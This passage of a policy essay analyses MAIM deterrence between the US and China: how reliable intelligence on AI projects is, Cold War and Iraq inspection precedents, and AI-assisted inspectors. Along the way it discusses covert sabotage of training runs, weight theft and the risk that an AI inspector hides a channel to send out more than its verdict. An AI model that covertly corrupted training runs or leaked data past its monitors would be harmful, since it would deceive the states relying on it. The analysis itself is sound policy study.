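The figure for intelligence is low because dangerous projects are rare. If ten of the 20 projects were dangerous, the same intelligence service would be correct on 90% of the projects it flagged.

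Whether a 32% chance is enough to justify an attack depends on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose that missing a dangerous project is nine times as bad as attacking a harmless one, and that an attack reliably works. If *p* is the chance that a project is dangerous, holding back has an expected harm of 9*p*, and attacking has an expected harm of 1 − *p*. Attacking does less expected harm when 9*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, which means when *p* is above 10%. A government relying on intelligence alone would therefore rationally attack every project its analysts flagged, even though about 68% of those attacks would hit harmless projects.

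If missing a dangerous project were more than 19 times as bad as attacking a harmless one, the threshold for attacking would drop below 5%. Since one project in 20 is dangerous, the state would then do better to attack even a project it knew nothing about.

A second intelligence source could also improve the odds. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, a project that both sources flagged would be dangerous about 81% of the time, almost as high as the figure for inspection. But requiring both to agree would raise the share of dangerous projects missed from 10% to 19%. The sources might also make the same mistakes, since a cloud computing service could look suspicious to a satellite analyst and an eavesdropper for the same reason. A fast recursion might also not leave time to wait for a second source.

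### Premature attacks

Rehman and colleagues at RAND warned of attacks based on poor intelligence. One of them, Mazarr, later argued in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that intelligence on a rival's progress is unlikely to be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. Mazarr also quotes the group's earlier warning that rivals watching each other so intensely could end up in "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror."

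Arnold explains how fear could set off an attack even if neither side was close to superintelligence. Each government would reason that its rival will attack if the rival thinks that government is close, so it should attack first. Each would also know that the other was reasoning the same way. Better intelligence about AI would only partly help, because each side would also need to know what the other side believed about its progress.

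A RAND paper quoted in the newsletter Import AI found that preventive attack is most likely if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. MAIM needs leaders to hold roughly these beliefs, because a government that dismissed superintelligence would not threaten anyone over it. But a government that took superintelligence very seriously would also be quick to attack on thin evidence.

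Hendrycks and Khoja answer that such dangers belong to any race for superintelligence. They add that countries with weak AI programs, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if they lost hope of disrupting or stealing a rival's best models. A game-theory model in RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* lends this some support. It starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China would both grow fastest by cooperating, but each has a reason not to. The dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage, and adding "wonder weapons" and the possibility of preemptive strikes makes the model less stable. The result depends on the payoffs assigned to each choice, but it suggests that states could end up sabotaging each other without adopting MAIM as a doctrine.

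If so, MAIM should be judged by whether it makes mistaken attacks rarer or less harmful than they would otherwise be. The escalation ladder should reduce the harm, since spoiling a harmless training run is a much smaller mistake than bombing a data center. Starting with mild measures also gives the other side a chance to explain itself. But the faster a recursion runs, the less time a state has to try the lower rungs, and the stronger the case for skipping them. The ladder probably works best against slow projects, for which waiting would have been the safest choice anyway.

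Other RAND researchers would rather reduce the incentive to attack. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making AI infrastructure resilient, which they hope would deter conflict without disrupting American progress. Mazarr suggests that the United States and China formally promise not to preempt each other's AI progress. He expects superintelligence to emerge unevenly from "a thousand incremental steps," with no single moment when one side could dominate the other.

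If Mazarr is right about that, a state could miss some of its rival's advances without serious harm, and recognizing a dangerous project in time would matter much less. But the plan calls for hiding and dispersing AI infrastructure while learning as much as possible about China's. If China followed the same advice, its infrastructure would be harder to learn about, and mistakes would do more harm if a sudden leap did turn out to be possible.

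### Drawing the line earlier

Abecassis would solve the recognition problem by having states object to something easier to see, either advanced chip manufacturing or the concentration of enough computing power for frontier AI development. They would object long before anyone had a model capable of an intelligence recursion.

A limit on concentrated compute would be easy to communicate, because it could be stated as a number of chips. It would also be fairly easy to monitor, at least for large sites, because satellites can reliably detect data centers that draw more than about ten megawatts. A state that caught its rival late would still have some time to respond, since the rival could have built an oversized data center without yet having developed a superintelligence.

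A limit on cluster size would do less well at ensuring that nobody can reach the feared outcome without crossing it. Better methods could let a small, hidden cluster do what once took a large one, so the limit would have to keep falling, toward sizes that are hard to spot by satellite. A ban on making new chips would leave existing ones running. Any limit low enough to be useful would probably require dismantling or dividing sites that companies have already built, such as Colossus 2.

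The main drawback of drawing lines earlier is that it would restrict harmless work, and Abecassis concedes that it would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI. The same chips are used to answer customers' questions and run scientific models, and satellite images cannot distinguish these uses from a bid for dominance. In the invented example, all 20 projects are large, so a limit on size would stop the 19 harmless ones along with the dangerous one, by policy rather than by mistake.

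Setting a limit that applies before an intelligence recursion begins could make the threat of attack harder to believe. Wildeford and Delaney note that people regard training AI as a normal, legitimate activity and missile strikes on data centers as unacceptable. A government that attacked a recursion could at least say it faced an emergency. One that attacked a chip factory, or a data center full of chatbots, would have to defend striking something ordinary because of what it might lead to. It would also have to hold its own companies to the same limit, or its rival would have little reason to accept one.

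Hendrycks and Khoja leave room for drawing earlier lines if a recursion proves too close to superintelligence. They would rely on transparency, which would let states set finer restrictions and check whether rivals complied. States could begin monitoring a crude cap on data center size with satellites alone, but a rule that spared the 19 harmless projects would require someone to look inside the buildings.

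## Whether espionage can replace inspection or lead to it

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to rely on espionage at first and eventually move to inspection, which would leave them guessing less about each other's intentions. They argue that a state able to sabotage its rivals' AI projects has the leverage to demand inspection. The rivals would have a reason to agree, since a state would gain little by attacking a data center that inspectors have found to be running only chatbots.

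### The circularity objection

In the MIRI essay, David Abecassis calls this argument circular. A state's threat to disable a rival's project if it crosses a certain line works only if the rival expects the state to notice the crossing. For a line such as an intelligence recursion, noticing would probably require inspection. The state therefore needs inspection before it can credibly make the threat that is meant to obtain inspection.

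Abecassis sees one solution, which is for the state to threaten targets with no clear link to dangerous AI, such as ordinary AI projects or assets outside AI. In effect, the red line would move from starting a recursion, which is hard to see from outside, to refusing inspectors, which is obvious.

Threatening to attack a state for refusing inspections is much more dangerous than threatening to sabotage its AI projects. Deterrence theorists distinguish denial, which makes a forbidden act fail, from punishment, which leaves the offender worse off even if the act succeeds. Sabotaging a dangerous AI project is denial. Attacking a power grid because its owner turned inspectors away is punishment, which theorists often consider less stable and more likely to escalate. Abecassis also compares such threats to blackmail, which states have reason to resist, and warns that any transparency won this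 way would need "the utmost scrutiny." A government forced to accept inspections will be tempted to choose which sites inspectors see.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer several of Abecassis's other objections but do not directly address this one. They hold more generally that deterrence can begin with what each state can do alone and "mature into a system of international verification."

This avoids the strict circularity, because a threat can work without reliable monitoring. A state that is merely suspicious may still attack, so the owner of a harmless project has a reason to invite inspectors and reduce the risk of a mistaken attack. In the invented example of 20 projects, inspection cut a harmless project's chance of setting off an alarm from 10% to 1%. Inspection is attractive because intelligence is unreliable, since an innocent state would gain no safety by opening its data centers if spies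 never made mistakes.

But inspection matters most for dangerous projects, and their owners have the least incentive to accept it because they would rather remain one suspect among many. An innocent government can also protect itself by hiding its projects better, without negotiating with anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja count on hiding and hardening being expensive and looking hostile. Those drawbacks may persuade some governments to accept inspection, but that is a prediction, and fear of spies has often made governments more secretive.

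### When spying becomes theft or provocation

A spy with enough access to test a rival's model may well be able to copy it. In their example escalation ladder, Hendrycks and colleagues class reading developers' messages and hacking their phones as espionage. They place stealing model weights a step higher, with covert sabotage such as degrading a training run or making chips fail more often.

Theft belongs there as a measure of how the victim would react, but unlike successful sabotage, it leaves the rival's model intact and gives a second state a copy. If the model could carry out an intelligence recursion, the second state could then start one too.

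The victim may also be unable to tell what the intruder came for. Someone who has broken into a laboratory's network could be reading messages, copying weights or preparing to corrupt the next training run. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to develop more cyberattacks that corrupt training runs, and point out that training runs are unpredictable enough to disguise sabotage. The same unpredictability could make an accident look like sabotage. A company that found a foreign intruder in March and lost a training run to a software bug in April might blame the intruder, and its government might retaliate for sabotage that never happened.

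A laboratory naturally responds to spying with secrecy. It tightens access, tells fewer employees what the project is for and perhaps plants false reports of slow progress. Each step makes the rival's next estimate less accurate, which gives the rival a reason to spy more aggressively or assume the worst. Most measures that keep out saboteurs also keep out spies, so following the paper's advice against hardening would mean tolerating some espionage.

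### From satellites to inspectors, 1972 to 1987

The United States and the Soviet Union made a bargain of this kind in May 1972, when they signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited missile defenses, and an Interim Agreement that froze the number of long-range missile launchers. Neither text provides for inspectors. Each side would check the other with its own "national technical means," chiefly satellites, sensors and signal interception. In Article XII of the ABM Treaty and Article V of the Interim Agreement, both governments promised not to interfere with those means or deliberately hide things from them.

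It would be hard to extend this bargain to spying on AI laboratories. A satellite can photograph a missile silo without affecting it, but a state that agreed not to interfere with hackers in a laboratory's network would also be letting them steal or damage the model. States could more plausibly agree not to disguise data centers from satellites.

The 1972 agreements also show the weakness of limiting only what satellites can count. Satellites can see a silo but not how many warheads its missile carries. The Interim Agreement froze launchers without limiting warheads, and both countries went on to fit more warheads to each missile. A cap on the size of data centers would have the same gap if better methods let developers do more with the same chips.

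The purpose of a facility was even harder to establish. In 1983, American satellites found the Soviet Union building a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. Moscow said the radar was for tracking spacecraft, which would have been legal, and admitted the violation only in 1989. The six-year dispute did little harm because the radar was still unfinished, but even six months could be far too long to argue over a suspected intelligence recursion.

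On-site inspection came with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. Under Article XI, inspectors checked each side's declarations, watched the destruction of missiles and made short-notice visits for 13 years. American inspectors also kept a permanent watch at the gates of a missile factory in Votkinsk. They had to check whether the missiles leaving it were banned SS-20s or SS-25s, intercontinental missiles that the Soviet Union could still make and whose first stage looked like the SS-20's.

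That is the nearest Cold War parallel to a data center that might be serving customers or running a recursion. It is also decent evidence for Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that espionage can lead to inspection. But inspection came 15 years after the 1972 agreements, and it followed Mikhail Gorbachev's reversal of a long-standing Soviet refusal to admit inspectors. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that the standoff they describe will last "some years."

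Inspection did not make intelligence unnecessary either. The INF Treaty still barred the parties from interfering with each other's national technical means, and its inspections ended in 2001. When American intelligence later concluded that Russia had tested a banned cruise missile, Russia denied it, and there were no longer inspections to help settle the dispute. The United States left the treaty in 2019.

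### Iraq, where both methods failed and succeeded

Iraq's record only partly supports preferring inspectors to spies. Before the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly checked the nuclear material that Iraq had declared, but they missed a secret weapons program, part of it at the same complex they were visiting. Intelligence agencies missed most of it too. According to the US Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), American planners started the air war with two nuclear targets, whereas inspectors uncovered more than 20 sites afterwards.

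The inspectors gained authority after the Gulf War, when the UN Security Council required Iraq to give them access to undeclared sites as well as declared ones. In June 1991, a team photographed trucks carrying away calutrons, large electromagnetic machines for enriching uranium, while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. The inspectors had used information from a defector and American overhead photographs to decide where to look, and being on site allowed them to establish what they had found.

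In October 2002, an American National Intelligence Estimate judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. The nuclear judgment rested partly on Iraq's purchase of aluminum tubes, which CIA analysts thought were for uranium centrifuges and Energy Department experts thought were for ordinary rockets. Like AI chips, the tubes had more than one possible use, and knowing about the purchase did not show which use Iraq intended.

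Inspectors returned that November and could examine the tubes and question the engineers. On March 7, 2003, the IAEA's director told the Security Council that they had found "no evidence or plausible indication" of a revived nuclear program. The United States and its allies invaded within two weeks. They found no stockpiles, and in 2005 a presidential commission called the intelligence agencies "dead wrong" in almost all of their prewar judgments about Iraq's weapons.

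Abecassis wrote that using broader attacks as leverage for transparency seemed unprecedented. The case of Iraq is a fairly close precedent. Iraq readmitted weapons inspectors under threat of invasion, but the government that had threatened it then didn't believe their findings. Iraq was also weak and under sanctions, and neither the United States nor China could expect to coerce the other in the same way.

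The Iraqi inspections also show how spying can undermine inspection. Newspapers reported in 1999 that American intelligence had used the UN mission to eavesdrop on Iraqi security forces, which supported Iraq's complaint that the inspectors were spies. An AI company would have even more reason to worry, because inspectors might leave with its most valuable secrets.

### Open Skies

Hendrycks and colleagues cite the Open Skies Treaty as a precedent for mutual observation. Dwight Eisenhower proposed the idea in 1955, but the Soviet Union refused. Countries signed a treaty in 1992, and it took effect in 2002. Members flew unarmed aircraft with agreed cameras over each other's territory. Other members could obtain the pictures, which was especially useful to countries without good satellites.

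The United States left the Open Skies Treaty in November 2020, accusing Russia of restricting flights, and Russia left in December 2021. The treaty lost its two most important members as relations between them got worse, which is when transparency would matter most in a standoff over AI. Flights would also add little to satellite images, because both show only the roof of a data center and the difficult questions are about what is happening inside.

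### An inspector that cannot give away secrets

Missiles were easier to inspect than AI development because a launcher is large, takes months to build and has one purpose. The same chips can serve customers one day and conduct AI research the next, so an occasional visit could miss the change. Deleting a model also proves less than destroying a missile, because a copy may exist elsewhere. AI inspectors would therefore need something like the permanent watch that US inspectors kept outside the Votkinsk missile factory, but inside the data center, where they could monitor what the chips were computing.

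No company wants a foreign official examining its code and commands, because a human inspector could not forget a clever training method after seeing it. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest giving the job to an AI, which would check the code and commands at the site against the limits that the owner had accepted. The AI would be confined to the building and report only whether the project complied, which in principle requires sending out just a single yes or no.

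This would help partly by making refusals more suspicious. Suppose one of a rival's 20 projects is dangerous and always refuses inspection. If 30% of the 19 harmless projects also refuse, to protect their secrets, there will be 6.7 refusals on average, and each has only about a 15% chance of coming from the dangerous project (1 ÷ 6.7). If inspection is safe enough that just 2% of harmless projects refuse, that chance rises to about 72% (1 ÷ 1.38). Inspection that protects secrets could thus loosen Abecassis's circle, since a state would learn something even from a refusal.

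The hard part is building an AI inspector that both sides trust. The host would worry that the AI had a hidden way to send out more than its verdict, while the inspecting state would worry that the host had tampered with the AI or was feeding it false records. Each side would want to examine the AI and its hardware thoroughly, and neither could let the other be the last to examine them. Even a perfect inspector would cover only declared sites, so satellites and spies would still be needed to search for others.

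Nuclear experts have worked on a simpler version of the problem. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA developed equipment to measure weapons plutonium in a sealed container and show only whether it met agreed criteria. The governments never put the system into use. An AI project is much harder to check than a container of plutonium because software can change after an inspection.

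Hendrycks and colleagues called AI-assisted inspection "speculative but increasingly plausible" in 2025. Six months later, Hendrycks and Khoja described the picture from newer verification work as "early yet promising." None of the understandings that Washington and Beijing announced in autumn 2026 provides for AI-assisted inspection. It is worth researching, but a government worried about an intelligence recursion in the next year or two could not count on having it.

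### Alternatives that need less knowledge

Some of MAIM's critics would prefer that states depend less on knowing exactly what their rivals are doing. Mazarr proposes a mutual promise not to preempt, supported by measures that make societies harder to harm, and calls this combination "Resilient Equilibrium." He argues that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War by giving each side a standing reason to attack first.

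Under this plan, a state would still need to know how quickly its rival's AI was advancing in different fields, who was behind an attack, and whether the promise not to preempt was sincere. Mazarr expects intelligence about AI to become more important than reporting on rival armed forces. But an error would usually do less harm than under MAIM, because it would lead to a badly chosen investment instead of a strike. The promise is the hardest of these to check, since preparations for a cyberattack are at least as easy to hide as an AI project.

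Under the *AGI Rideout* strategy proposed by Frelinger and Mueller, the United States would make the AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter its rivals' AI-enabled military capabilities as they appeared. It would not try to win the race or slow it. It would mainly need to know what weapons a rival was about to field. Intelligence agencies are used to finding this out, since armed forces have to test weapons and train people to use them. But knowing about new weapons would help little if superintelligence produced them faster than anyone could build defenses.

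Negotiated limits ask for the most knowledge. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. Even if both governments prefer that outcome, each has to believe that the other is holding back. The following invented payoffs show how much confidence this could take:

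| Payoff to one state | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 4 | 0 |
| State races | 3 | 2 |

If *q* is the chance that the rival is holding back, restraint is worth 4*q* and racing is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), so restraint is better when *q* is above two-thirds. But Hendrycks and colleagues regard being left behind as a threat to a state's survival. If the payoff for holding back alone is −6 instead of 0, the state needs to be about 89% sure that its rival is holding back. Espionage might provide two-thirds confidence about large projects, but 89% would be difficult to reach without inspection, particularly for projects that satellites cannot find.

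### The US-China talks in 2026

The United States and China agreed in May to hold new talks on AI safety, but they are not yet discussing limits of this kind. In September, Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, reported a proposal for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that threatened national security. Espionage was already making the diplomacy harder, because it took place amid accusations of AI theft.

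Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, noted that Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that month had ended without a formal AI agreement. But late that night, the White House released a fact sheet announcing a channel for communicating about incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence," President Trump's preferred term for AI. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) confirmed both from the Chinese side and said that the next round of the dialogue would take place in November. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other.

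Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The agreement would be extremely hard to verify, since a foreign observer can't tell from a missile launch whether a person approved it. It also leaves both countries free to develop superintelligence, because it concerns only the use of AI in war.

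The two leaders seem to want different things from further talks. A Euronews headline summed up their positions that week: *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, with tariff cuts and a trade truce still to settle.

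The talks may provide useful information even if they never produce a treaty. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported former officials' view that the talks give Washington insight into China's AI advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials choose what to tell Americans, so their statements are hardly independent evidence. Still, a government that has just found an intruder in a laboratory, or lost a training run for no obvious reason, could use the incident channel to question the other side before deciding whether to retaliate.
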